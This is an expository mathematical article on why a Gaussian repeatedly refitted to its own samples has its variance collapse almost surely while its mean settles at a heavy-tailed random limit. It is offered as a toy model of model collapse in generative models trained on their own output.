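# Repeatedly refitting a Gaussian to its own samples: why the variance collapses while the mean wanders

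## What is refitted, and what does one refit do to the mean and the variance?

A Gaussian, or normal distribution, is the bell-shaped curve that statisticians use for quantities such as measurement errors. Its mean μ and variance σ² determine it completely. The mean is the centre of the curve, and the variance is the average squared distance of a draw from the mean. The square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation, and about two thirds of all draws land within one standard deviation of the mean. In practice, μ and σ² are unknown, and fitting a Gaussian means estimating them from a finite sample of n draws.

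The process starts with a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². We draw n points from it, fit a new Gaussian to those points, and discard them. We then draw n fresh points from the new Gaussian, fit again, and so on. Each round of drawing and fitting is a generation, indexed by k, and the original Gaussian is generation 0. A run is a complete chain of generations. Two runs with the same starting Gaussian and the same n differ only in their random draws.

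Machine-learning researchers took up this exercise because they worry about a similar problem in generative models, which learn from examples to produce text or images. The training data for these models increasingly includes the output of earlier models, and quality may decay from one model to the next. This decay is usually called model collapse, although some authors use the term for a vanishing variance and others for a growing error. A Gaussian is about the simplest generative model. It learns two numbers from a sample and can produce new samples, and one can work out by hand what happens to it.

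### Two estimators of the variance

The obvious estimate of the mean is the sample average, X̄. Two estimators of the variance are common, and both start with the sum of squared deviations from X̄. The unbiased estimator divides this sum by n − 1, and the maximum-likelihood estimator divides it by n. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the mean and variance that give the observed sample the highest probability density.

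Division by n gives a variance that is too small on average, by the factor 1 − 1/n. The deviations run from the sample's own average, which always sits in the middle of the sample, and not from the true mean. In symbols:

Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² = Σ(Xᵢ − μ)² − n(X̄ − μ)²

On average the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n − 1 therefore gives exactly σ² on average.

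For a single fit to 100 points, the two variance estimates differ by one per cent, which rarely matters, but in a loop the difference compounds. Under maximum likelihood, the expected variance after k generations is σ₀²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ, so with n = 100 only about 37% of it remains after 100 generations. Under the unbiased estimator, the expected variance stays at σ₀². *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) finds that estimator bias speeds up the loss of diversity in models that train on their own output, and proposes a way to remove the bias. Removing it slows the loss but does not prevent it, because the fitted variance goes to zero in almost every run under either estimator. Below, the estimator is the unbiased one unless stated otherwise.

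### The recursion

Write each point that comes from generation k as Xᵢ = μₖ + σₖZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, that is, Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of n such variables is again Gaussian with mean 0, and its variance is 1/n. The new mean is therefore

μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + σₖZ/√n

with Z standard normal. For the variance, subtract the sample average from each point. The old mean μₖ cancels and the deviations are σₖ(Zᵢ − Z̄), where Z̄ is the average of the Zᵢ. Call the sum of the squares of the bracketed terms Q. Then

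σₖ₊₁² = σₖ²Q/(n − 1)

for the unbiased estimator, and σₖ²Q/n for maximum likelihood. Q follows the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent standard normals.

The textbook chapter *Properties of a Normal Sample* explains geometrically why n − 1 appears even though the sum has n terms. The argument is a special case of a theorem that the statistician William Cochran proved in 1934. The n values Zᵢ are the coordinates of one point in n-dimensional space. The density of that point depends only on its distance from the origin, so the coordinates remain independent standard normals however the axes are rotated. If the first axis is rotated to lie along the direction in which all the Zᵢ are equal, the coordinate on that axis is √n Z̄. The other n − 1 coordinates describe what remains after the average is subtracted,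 and the sum of their squares is Q.

In the same picture, Z̄ depends only on the first coordinate and Q only on the rest, so the sample mean and sample variance of a Gaussian sample are independent. Much of the later theory relies on this fact. *Normal samples*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, derives it algebraically by splitting the joint density into a factor for the mean and a factor for the deviations. Knowing that a refit moved the mean far to the right therefore doesn't help predict whether it raised or lowered the variance. Only the Gaussian has this property.

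Although the new mean and variance are independent within one refit, the sequence of means depends on the sequence of variances. In the formula for the mean, σₖ scales the next step, and σₖ is the result of all earlier changes to the variance. The variances do not depend on the means, because μₖ does not appear in the formula for the variance. One could therefore generate the entire history of the variance first and add the mean's steps afterwards.

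Neither formula contains μ₀ or σ₀². Once a fit has moved off the original mean, the next sample centres on the new mean, and nothing pulls it back. The starting values only set the origin and scale. With displacements from μ₀ measured in multiples of σ₀ and variances in multiples of σ₀², every run is statistically the same as one that starts from mean 0 and variance 1.

One refit moves the mean by a random step with standard deviation σₖ/√n. *Properties of a Normal Sample* derives from the chi-squared distribution that the unbiased variance estimator has variance 2σₖ⁴/(n − 1). The refit therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor with standard deviation √(2/(n − 1)).

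| Sample size n | Typical step of the mean, in units of σₖ | Typical relative change of the variance (unbiased) | Average variance factor under maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.9999 |

At n = 100, the variance fluctuates by about 14% in one refit, while maximum likelihood underestimates it by only 1% on average. This makes it hard to tell the maximum-likelihood and unbiased estimators apart on a plot of only a few generations.

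### Two generations by hand

Take n = 4 and start from mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the four draws are −0.6, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5. They add up to 1.2, so the new mean is 0.3. The deviations from 0.3 are −0.9, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 1.50. The unbiased estimate of the variance is 1.50/3 = 0.50; maximum likelihood gives 1.50/4 = 0.375. (Measured from the true mean of 0, the squares sum to 1.86. The difference of 0.36 is 4 × 0.3², as the identity above requires.)

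With the unbiased estimator, generation 1 is a Gaussian with mean 0.3 and variance 0.50. Its standard deviation is about 0.71, and the next four draws come from this narrower curve. Suppose they are −0.8, −0.2, 0.1 and 1.3. Their average is 0.1, and their deviations from it are −0.9, −0.3, 0 and 1.2. The squared deviations sum to 2.34, so the variance of generation 2 is 2.34/3 = 0.78.

The recursion's Z was 0.6 in the first refit and about −0.57 in the second. These values are nearly equal in size, but the mean moved by 0.3 the first time and only 0.2 the second because σ had fallen from 1 to 0.71. The variance was multiplied by 0.50 and then by 1.56, which left it at about 0.78, still below its starting value of 1.

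If both refits had used maximum likelihood with the same underlying random draws, generation 2 would have had a variance of 0.44 and a mean of about 0.13. The variance is smaller by a factor of (3/4)². The mean also differs, even though both versions estimate it the same way, because the smaller variance in generation 1 shortened the mean's second step.

### Three terms from probability theory

A game of double or nothing illustrates all three. The pot starts at one coin. On each toss of a fair coin, heads doubles the pot and tails empties it for good.

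A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. The pot is a martingale because it is equally likely to double or vanish, so its average stays the same. The fitted mean is a martingale because Z averages zero. Under the unbiased estimator, the fitted variance is also a martingale, because Q averages n − 1. Under maximum likelihood, the expected next variance is lower than the present one, so the fitted variance is a supermartingale.

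"Almost surely" means with probability one. The pot almost surely reaches zero, because it stays above zero only if every flip lands heads, and an endless run of heads has probability zero.

Convergence in mean square requires instead that the squared distance to the limit, averaged over all runs, go to zero. The share of heads in n tosses converges to one half in this sense, with an average squared error of 1/(4n). The pot does not converge to zero in this sense. After k tosses it holds 2ᵏ coins with probability 1/2ᵏ and otherwise nothing, so the average of its square is 2ᵏ, which grows without limit even though almost every game has ended. The fitted variance behaves rather like the pot, but less abruptly.

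### Where the model came from and what the first simulations showed

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) brought the Gaussian loop into the debate in *The Curse of Recursion*, the paper that named model collapse. They used the one-dimensional case with the unbiased estimators, and noted that maximum likelihood would give a biased variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave a version for several dimensions in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. In that version, the original data need not be Gaussian, as long as they are not all identical, because the first fit produces a Gaussian and every later fit uses samples from a Gaussian.

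In the general scheme in both papers, each new dataset can mix points from the newly fitted model, the previous generation's distribution and the original distribution, in proportions α, β and γ. The Gaussian example uses only the newly fitted model, so β = γ = 0. The 2023 text and the first printing in Nature mistakenly gave α = γ = 0, which would exclude points from the newly fitted model. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrects the description. The calculations do not depend on this error.

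In July 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues described the same loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, as part of a study of image generators. Their version multiplies the variance by a factor λ ≤ 1 before each round of sampling, to imitate users who keep only the most typical outputs; λ = 1 gives the plain loop. They described both the random walk of the mean and the collapse of the variance, and attributed them solely to the error of estimating parameters from random data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) still bases its analysis on a multivariate Gaussian loop.

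In the first simulations, Shumailov and colleagues plotted the fitted mean and standard deviation over the generations, with a single run for each of several sample sizes. Both quantities moved noticeably away from their starting values unless the sample was very large, on the order of 100,000 points, and they remarked that the curves looked much like a random walk. That description fits the mean, but it is less helpful for the standard deviation, because one run cannot separate a downward tendency from chance movement, and at large n the chance movement is easier to see. They also report that with ten million points, an estimate of a mean of zero was still off by about 0.00025. This matches the recursion, since the average absolute value of Z/√n at that sample size is 0.00025 for a Gaussian of variance 1.

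Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, wrote the recursion in the form given above and plotted 25 runs, all starting from mean 0 and variance 1, with n = 100. In every run the standard deviation falls toward zero. The means also settle, but at different values from run to run. Suresh and colleagues also give a proof, since 25 runs can't establish what happens in all possible runs.

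*Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R*, a web page, gives a short R program that simulates 10,000 runs of 1,000 generations at each of four sample sizes from 10 to 10,000. The standard deviation declines at every sample size, quickly for small samples and slowly for large ones. But the program averages over the runs before plotting, so the plotted mean stays at zero, as it must for a martingale, and the plot does not show the scatter of final positions visible in the 25 separate curves.

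## Why does the variance go to zero even when its estimator is unbiased?

The average over runs is also misleading for the variance. Under the unbiased estimator, the expected variance stays at σ₀² forever, yet the standard deviation falls toward zero in all 25 runs that Suresh and colleagues plotted. This is possible because each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor, and repeated random multiplication can keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in almost every run.

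### A fair game with a shrinking stake

Suppose a player starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the stake by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. The two factors average 1, so the expected stake remains 1 however long the game lasts. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the stake by 0.75. A player with 50 heads in 100 tosses ends up with 0.75⁵⁰, less than a millionth of the original stake. A player needs at least 64 heads to be ahead after 100 tosses, and only about one player in 300 gets that many.

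Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Heads adds 0.405 to the natural logarithm of the stake and tails subtracts 0.693, so the logarithm changes by an average of −0.144 per toss. The share of heads approaches one half in a long game, so the logarithm falls without limit and the stake almost surely goes to zero.

The expected stake stays at 1 because a few players win enormous amounts. A player who gets 75 heads in 100 tosses ends with a stake of about 480,000. Only about three players in ten million get 75 heads or more, but they account for more than half of the expected stake.

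### The proof for the fitted variance

The recursion has the same structure. One refit multiplies the variance by U = Q/(n − 1), where Q is the chi-squared variable from the recursion. U averages 1 and does not depend on the current variance. After k generations,

σₖ² = σ₀² U₁U₂⋯Uₖ

where the factors are independent and all have the same distribution. Shumailov and colleagues already wrote the variance as a product of this kind in 2023, but they used it to compute averages over runs. To see what happens within a run, take logarithms:

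log σₖ² = log σ₀² + log U₁ + log U₂ + … + log Uₖ

Because the logarithm curves downward, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of log U is smaller than the logarithm of the average of U, unless U is constant. The average of U is 1 and log 1 is zero, so log U has a negative average. By the law of large numbers, the sum of the k terms divided by k almost surely approaches that negative average, so the sum goes to minus infinity and σₖ² goes to zero. This holds for every sample size n ≥ 2.

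We can also prove the collapse without logarithms. The fitted variance is a nonnegative martingale, so by a standard theorem it almost surely converges to a finite value. Suresh and colleagues point out that this alone does not establish collapse, because the limit could be positive and could differ from run to run. But if the limit were positive, the ratio of each variance to the previous one would have to approach 1. That ratio is a fresh draw of U in every generation, so it never stops fluctuating (by about 14% at n = 100), and the limit must therefore be zero.

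Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives a full proof using the logarithmic argument that also covers sample sizes that change between generations. For constant n, Ott also shows that in almost every run the variance stays below C exp(−k/(2(n − 1))) at every generation k, where C is finite and differs from run to run. A run can stay wide for a long time, but its variance eventually shrinks at least exponentially.

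### How fast a typical run contracts

The average of log U is the log-drift rate, the average change in the logarithm of the variance per generation. To estimate it roughly, suppose each refit raises or lowers the variance by a typical fraction, s = √(2/(n − 1)). An increase by s followed by a decrease by s multiplies the variance by (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s², a loss of 2/(n − 1) over two generations, or about 1/(n − 1) per generation. With n = 100, these equal percentage changes multiply the variance by 1.142 × 0.858 ≈ 0.980, a loss of 2%.

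The exact rate is

ψ((n − 1)/2) − log((n − 1)/2)

where ψ is the digamma function. This is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Ott uses a known inequality for ψ to show that the rate is always below −1/(n − 1), and for large n the two are almost equal.

Maximum likelihood multiplies the variance by an additional factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation. This adds log(1 − 1/n), or about −1/n, to the log-drift rate, bringing it to about −2/n. The half-lives in the table are the number of generations a typical run takes to lose half its variance.

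| Sample size n | Log-drift rate, unbiased | Half-life, unbiased | Log-drift rate, maximum likelihood | Half-life, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.369 | 1.9 | −0.657 | 1.1 |
| 10 | −0.115 | 6.0 | −0.221 | 3.1 |
| 100 | −0.0101 | 68 | −0.0202 | 34 |
| 10,000 | −0.000100 | 6,930 | −0.000200 | 3,470 |

These rates describe a tendency over many generations. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes progressive variance shrinkage, which is accurate over the long run but not for every refit. About 44% of refits raise the variance at n = 10, and about 48% do at n = 100.

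Random variation also hides the downward drift at first. After k generations, the logarithm of the variance has fallen by about k/n on average. Its standard deviation across runs is about √(2k/n), because log U has a variance of about 2/(n − 1) (Ott gives the exact formula). The scatter is larger than the average fall until k reaches about 2n. At n = 100, about 24% of runs still have a variance above σ₀² after 100 generations, and about 1% do after 1,000. With 100,000 points per generation, a plot of a few thousand generations shows almost only chance movement.

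### Three rates for the same process

The apparent speed of the collapse depends on which quantity is averaged. Because the average variance stays constant, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) averaged the standard deviation in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. In one dimension, they found that the expected standard deviation after k generations is exactly αᵏσ₀, where α is the average of √U. Jensen's inequality, applied to the square root, shows that α is less than 1. It approaches 1 as n grows, so larger samples slow the decline. They also proved a version for covariance matrices.

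One formula connects their rate to the others. For large n, the average of the variance raised to a power t is approximately

σ₀²ᵗ exp(−t(1 − t)k/n)

With t = 1 this is the expected variance, and the exponent is zero, so it stays constant. With t = 1/2 it is the expected standard deviation, which falls like exp(−k/4n). A typical run follows the average of the log variance, so its variance falls like exp(−k/n) and its standard deviation like exp(−k/2n). For n = 100, the three compare as follows, in units of the starting values.

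| Generation | Expected variance | Expected standard deviation | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

For powers above 1, the exponent is positive and the average grows. For example, the average of σₖ⁴, the squared variance, grows by a factor of 1 + 2/(n − 1) each generation. The spread of the fitted variance around its constant mean therefore keeps growing, even though the variance tends to zero in nearly every run.

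As in the coin game, rare runs keep the expected variance at σ₀². At n = 100 and generation 1,000, the expectation depends mainly on runs whose variance has grown to thousands or tens of thousands of times σ₀². Only a few runs in a million reach 20,000 times σ₀². A simulation of 10,000 runs will usually miss the most extreme ones and give an average variance well below σ₀². That average underestimates the expected variance but better describes what most runs do.

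The average standard deviation gives less weight to extreme runs, so 10,000 runs are enough to estimate it fairly well, but it still overstates the typical value. The program in *Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R* averages standard deviations, and at n = 100 its curve should end near 8% of the starting value after 1,000 generations, while the typical run falls to about 0.6%.

### A bound on the time to collapse

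Almost-sure convergence sets no deadline. For practical purposes one would like to know how likely it is that the standard deviation is still above some threshold ε after k generations. Suresh and colleagues prove that, for n ≥ 3,

Pr(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1))

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average A exceeds ε with probability at most A/ε. It applies the inequality to the standard deviation rather than the variance, because the variance's average never falls. The standard deviation's average is σ₀ times k factors, each equal to the average of √U, which is a ratio of gamma functions. This ratio is at most (1 + 1/(2(n − 1)))^(−1/2), by an inequality that John Gurland published in 1956, and a little algebra shows that this bound is at most exp(−1/(4n − 1)). Multiplying σ₀ by the k factors and dividing by ε gives the theorem.

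The bound also gives another proof of almost-sure collapse. Its values for generation t and all later generations form a geometric series with a finite sum. The probability that the standard deviation exceeds ε in at least one of these generations is at most this sum, which goes to zero as t increases.

Running the loop for more than (4n − 1) log(σ₀/(εδ)) generations is enough to make the probability that the standard deviation exceeds ε smaller than δ. For n = 100, the formula gives about 2,100 generations for 95% certainty that the standard deviation has dropped below a tenth of its starting value. Treating the logarithm of the variance as approximately Gaussian gives about 1,300, and the median run reaches that level after about 450. The bound is loose, and Suresh and colleagues list the gap between it and the exact time to collapse as an open problem. They write in their abstract that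 the standard deviation reduces to zero at roughly n iterations. This is best read as a statement about scaling, since the typical standard deviation after n generations is still about 61% of its starting value.

In simulated runs with n = 10, σ₀ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about generation 90. By then only about 11% of runs remain above the threshold, and the median run crossed it around generation 40. The bound does better at late generations. For large n, the probability that a run is still above the threshold falls roughly like exp(−k/4n), which is close to the rate in the theorem. That rate describes the runs that collapse slowest. A typical run's standard deviation shrinks faster, roughly like exp(−k/2n).

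The clearest improvement of Suresh and colleagues' bound over that of Bertrand and colleagues is its explicit formula. Bertrand and colleagues left α as an expected value, which shows that the decline is exponential but does not show directly how the time it takes scales with n. Suresh and colleagues evaluated the older bound by simulation and report that theirs is noticeably better over a wide range of generations.

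The simple formula in the theorem cannot explain that advantage. Both results use α, the average of √U, which Gurland's inequality slightly overestimates. At n = 10, α is 0.9727, while exp(−1/(4n − 1)) is 0.9747. But the proof also contains a more general bound, obtained by applying Markov's inequality to the variance raised to any power between 0 and 1 and choosing the best power for each generation. At n = 10 and generation 90, this lowers the bound from just under 1 to about 0.47. Suresh and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for maximum likelihood, since that estimator always gives the smaller variance.

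### What estimator bias contributes

A common explanation is that the Gaussian collapses because its estimator is biased. *Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R* gives a careful version of this argument. A sample easily misses a few extreme points, so its standard deviation tends to be too small. Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased, as noted on the page, but taking the square root makes the standard deviation estimate biased again. According to the page, this bias produces a "gambler's ruin" over many generations, in which the standard deviation shrinks and does not recover.

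The estimated standard deviation is biased low by a fraction 1 − α per generation, about 0.25% at n = 100, but this bias does not explain the collapse. The variance estimates in the same run are unbiased, and they collapse too. The bias is also too small, since it accounts for a decline like exp(−k/4n), while the standard deviation in a typical run falls like exp(−k/2n). Removing the bias exactly would only slow the collapse, because the standard deviation would then be a product of independent factors with mean 1, and the same proof would apply.

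The process also differs from gambler's ruin, because a ruined gambler has to stop, whereas the fitted variance almost surely stays above zero at every finite generation. Nearly half of all refits at n = 100 increase the variance, but an increase and a decrease of the same percentage leave a net loss.

Maximum likelihood adds a bias that affects how fast the variance collapses. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) show in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that, even when the fit uses a pool of accumulated data, the maximum-likelihood covariance is too small on average by exactly the covariance of the estimated mean. For a single fit in one dimension, this is the familiar shortfall of σ²/n.

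Dividing by n − 1 removes this shortfall and with it about half of the log-drift rate. The other half comes from random fluctuation, which rescaling by n/(n − 1) does not remove. The fluctuation in a single refit is of order 1/√n, but upward and downward fluctuations nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of order 1/n, the same order as the bias. The unbiased estimator therefore roughly doubles the half-life, whether the sample has a hundred points or ten thousand.

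## How far does the mean travel, and does it stop?

Each refit moves the mean by σₖZ/√n, so the steps shorten as the variance collapses. In almost every run they shorten fast enough that the mean settles at a finite value, and for large n it settles within 0.82σ₀ of the original mean in half of all runs. Yet the average squared displacement keeps growing in proportion to the number of generations, as in a random walk with constant step size, because the mean moves extremely far in a small share of runs.

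### The average squared displacement

Adding up the steps of the first k generations gives

μₖ − μ₀ = (σ₀Z₁ + σ₁Z₂ + … + σₖ₋₁Zₖ)/√n

where the Z's are independent standard normals. Because the fitted mean is a martingale, its average over all runs stays at μ₀.

For the typical size of the displacement, square the sum. A product of two different terms contains a later Z that is independent of everything else in the product, so all such products average zero. What remains is σ₀² + σ₁² + … + σₖ₋₁², divided by n. Under the unbiased estimator each of these variances averages σ₀², and the average squared displacement is exactly

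σ₀²k/n

The mean's average squared displacement reaches σ₀² at generation n and grows without limit. A random walk whose steps all stayed the same size as the first, σ₀/√n, would match this average at every generation.

Shumailov and colleagues found this growth with an approximation for large samples and noted that an ordinary random walk scales the same way. Ott proved that the formula is exact by adding the average variance of each new step to the variance of the mean so far.

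With maximum likelihood, the expected variance is instead multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, and the same sum comes to σ₀²(1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ). The average squared displacement therefore never exceeds σ₀², whatever the sample size, whereas with the other estimator it grows without bound.

### Why almost every run settles

The mean settles only if the variance falls fast enough, because a random walk can keep drifting even as its steps shrink to zero. For example, if the kth step has standard deviation 1/√k, the step variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to infinity, so the walk keeps drifting over ever larger distances.

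Suresh and colleagues argue that every path of the mean converges because the variance goes to zero and each step is Gaussian with variance σₖ²/n. As the example shows, the argument must also establish how fast the variance shrinks. They also remark that the standard martingale convergence theorem does not apply immediately, since it requires the average of |μₖ| to stay bounded, and it is not apparent that it does.

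Their own bound on the standard deviation fills both gaps. The average length of a Gaussian step is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, and the expected standard deviation after k generations is αᵏσ₀, with α below 1. The average step lengths therefore form a geometric series, with the sum

σ₀√(2/(πn))/(1 − α)

At n = 100 this is about 32σ₀. Because the total length of the mean's path is finite on average, it is finite in almost every run, and a path of finite length must converge. The same sum bounds the average of |μₖ − μ₀|, but the mean usually ends up far closer to its starting point than 32σ₀ because steps to the left and right are equally likely and mostly cancel.

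Ott's proof uses the variances of the steps instead of their lengths. It has three parts:

1. In almost every run, the fitted variance obeys the exponential bound from the proof of collapse, C exp(−k/(2(n − 1))).
2. Given the past, the next step of the mean has variance σₖ²/n. By the bound, these step variances add up to a finite total. For constant n the bound is a geometric series, and the total is less than 2C.
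3. A martingale with finite variance at every generation converges in almost every run in which its step variances, each computed from the past, have a finite total.

The theorem in the third part is consistent with the linear growth of the average squared displacement because it only requires the total of the step variances to be finite in each run. The average of these totals over runs can be infinite, and under the unbiased estimator it is. To prove the theorem, we fix a level L and freeze each run just before its running total would exceed L. The frozen martingale has an average squared displacement of at most L, so it converges by the standard martingale convergence theorem. A run with a finite total never freezes once L is large enough, so its path converges.

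In exact arithmetic the mean never stops completely, because each generation still adds a tiny step, but on a computer it does stop. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the process must eventually end in a distribution concentrated on a single point. For the Gaussian this happens once σₖ is well below the gap between neighbouring representable numbers near μₖ, because all n draws then round to the same value and the next fitted variance is zero. Starting from mean 0 and variance 1 with n = 100, a typical run in standard 64-bit arithmetic should reach this point after roughly 7,500 generations.

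### Where the mean comes to rest

Both proofs show that the mean converges, but neither gives the distribution of its limit. For large n, we derive that distribution here by combining the recursion with a known identity.

Generate the whole history of the variance first, as the recursion allows. Given that history, the mean's steps are independent Gaussians, and their sum is Gaussian with variance σ₀²V, where

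V = (σ₀² + σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/(nσ₀²)

The final displacement is therefore σ₀√V Z, where Z is standard normal and independent of V. The only remaining unknown is the distribution of V.

Measure time in units of n generations, so that t = k/n. Per unit of time, the logarithm of the variance then changes by about −1 on average, with a variance of about 2. For large n, the logarithm of σₖ²/σ₀² therefore behaves like

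−t + √2 Wₜ

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose position at time t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t. The sum in V becomes the integral of exp(−t + √2 Wₜ) over all t from zero to infinity.

This integral is well known in finance and actuarial science. Kardaras and Robertson (2016), in *Continuous-time perpetuities and time reversal of diffusions*, study payment streams that continue forever and whose present value depends on random discounting. In the Gaussian loop the shrinking variance plays the part of the discount factor, and V corresponds to the value of a constant stream. Dufresne found the distribution in 1990. In the form that *Exponential functionals of Brownian motion, I* gives, the integral of exp(2Bₛ − 2as) over all s has the same distribution as 1/(2γₐ), where B is Brownian motion, a is any positive number, and γₐ is a gamma variable with shape a.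 Substituting t = 2s turns this into

∫ exp(−at + √2 Wₜ) dt = 1/γₐ in distribution

The unbiased estimator has a = 1, and γ₁ is an exponential variable E with mean 1, so V has the distribution of 1/E.

One can also find this without the identity. The first step of the mean contributes 1/n to V. After the first refit the loop starts again with its variance multiplied by U, the random factor from the variance recursion, so the rest of V is a fresh copy multiplied by U:

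V = 1/n + UV′

For large n, the added 1/n shifts the density f of V slightly to the right, and multiplication by U spreads it out. V and V′ have the same distribution, so the two effects must cancel. Expanding to order 1/n gives

f(x) = d/dx (x²f(x))

and the solution is f(x) = exp(−1/x)/x², which is the density of 1/E. *Beta-gamma algebra identities and Lie-theoretic exponential functionals of Brownian motion* (2014) proves Dufresne's identity in a related way. The proof runs the Brownian motion backwards in time, which turns the integral into a process with a stable long-run distribution, and then checks that the gamma distribution fits.

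The final displacement is therefore σ₀Z/√E. A standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent exponential of mean 1 follows Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Statisticians know the t distributions from estimating a mean when the variance is also unknown. They look like the Gaussian in the middle but have heavier tails, and the fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails. With 2 degrees of freedom there is a simple formula for the probability of ending more than xσ₀ from the original mean:

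1 − x/√(x² + 2)

Setting this to one half gives x = √(2/3), so the median final distance is about 0.82σ₀.

For maximum likelihood, a = 2, because the variance falls about twice as fast. V then has the distribution of 1/γ₂, where γ₂ is the sum of two independent exponential variables, and the final displacement is σ₀/√2 times a Student t variable with 4 degrees of freedom. The median size of this displacement is about 0.52σ₀, and its mean square is σ₀², which matches the exact formula above.

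| Distance from the original mean | Runs that settle farther away, unbiased | Runs that settle farther away, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ₀ | 67% | 52% |
| 1σ₀ | 42% | 23% |
| 2σ₀ | 18% | 4.7% |
| 3σ₀ | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 5σ₀ | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| 10σ₀ | 0.99% | 0.015% |

In the unbiased column, the mean travels more than 5σ₀ in about one run in 27. If its final position followed a Gaussian with the same median distance, fewer than one run in 25,000 would go that far.

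Random fluctuation in the variance produces these tails. If every run followed the typical path, with the variance falling exactly like exp(−t), V would equal 1 and the final positions would be Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. Their median distance from μ₀ would be 0.67σ₀, not far below the 0.82σ₀ found when the variance fluctuates. The fluctuation has a modest effect on the middle of the distribution but a very large effect on the tails.

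### Sample size sets the duration, not the distance

The sample size n does not appear in either limiting distribution because its two effects cancel. A larger n shortens each step of the mean, since the step variance is σₖ²/n, but it also slows the variance's collapse, so the number of generations over which the mean moves appreciably grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 points per generation, the mean takes about a hundred times as many generations to settle as with 100 points, and it settles about as far from μ₀.

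For a fixed number of generations, larger samples keep the mean much closer to its starting value. After 10 generations, the root-mean-square displacement (the square root of the average squared displacement) is 0.32σ₀ with 100 points and 0.03σ₀ with 10,000. But if the loop runs until the mean settles, a larger sample only delays the loss of the original mean.

The calculation assumed a large n, when the variance changes little in one refit. A theorem about random recursions gives an independent check on the tails that needs no such assumption. Let D be the final displacement in units of σ₀. After the first refit, the rest of the run is again a fresh copy of the process, with all distances multiplied by √U. Therefore

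D = √U D′ + Z/√n

This is a perpetuity equation, which has the form X = AX + B. As *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) recounts, Kesten proved that its solution can have a power-law tail even when A and B have light tails. The probability that |X| exceeds x then falls like x^(−κ), where the tail exponent κ is the positive number for which A^κ has mean 1.

*Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) lists the conditions. A must be nonnegative, the averages of |B|^κ and of A^κ times the positive part of log A must be finite, and the values of log A must not all be multiples of one fixed number. The loop meets all of these because U has a continuous distribution and both U and Z have finite averages of every positive power.

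With the unbiased estimator, A is √U, so A² is U, which averages 1. The exponent is therefore exactly 2 for every sample size, as in the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so the final displacement has infinite variance at every n, not only in the limit. Under maximum likelihood, A⁴ averages 1 − 1/n², so the exponent is slightly above 4. It is about 4.01 at n = 100 and approaches 4 as n grows, again in agreement with the limit.

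The theorem also gives the height of the tail. The formula in *On the stationary tail index of iterated random Lipschitz functions* (2014), applied to D, implies that under the unbiased estimator the probability that the mean ends more than xσ₀ from its starting point is close to c/x² for large x. Here 1/c is n times the average of U log U. The t distribution from the large-sample calculation has c = 1, and the exact values are 0.99 for n = 100, 0.93 for n = 10 and 0.84 for n = 4. Even with four points per generation, very distant final positions are nearly as common as the large-sample calculation predicts.

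### The runs that carry the average

The mean needs long steps to travel many σ₀, so the variance must grow before it collapses. Under the unbiased estimator, the fitted variance behaves like a player's stake in a fair game that eventually falls to zero. If a player starts with a stake of 1 and plays until reaching 100 or losing everything, the average outcome must still be 1, so the probability of reaching 100 is 1/100. For large n, the same argument shows that the variance reaches 100σ₀² at some point in about one run in 100. The standard deviation in such a run has grown to 10σ₀, and the mean typically moves by a distance of that order before the variance collapses. In general, a displacement of about xσ₀ requires a variance of about x²σ₀², which occurs in roughly one run in x², giving the exponent of 2 again.

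This tail is only just heavy enough to make the average squared displacement infinite. Runs that settle between 10σ₀ and 20σ₀ from μ₀ contribute about 1.4σ₀² to that average. Runs that settle between 20σ₀ and 40σ₀ are a quarter as common, but their squared displacements are four times as large, so they contribute the same amount, as does each further doubling of the distance.

In the runs that contribute most to the mean's average squared displacement, the variance grows by a factor of about exp(k/n) after k generations, and the mean can have moved about exp(k/2n) times σ₀. Every n further generations extend this range by a factor of √e, or about 1.65, and displacements in the added range contribute another σ₀² to the average. The average keeps rising at this rate long after the mean has settled in nearly all runs.

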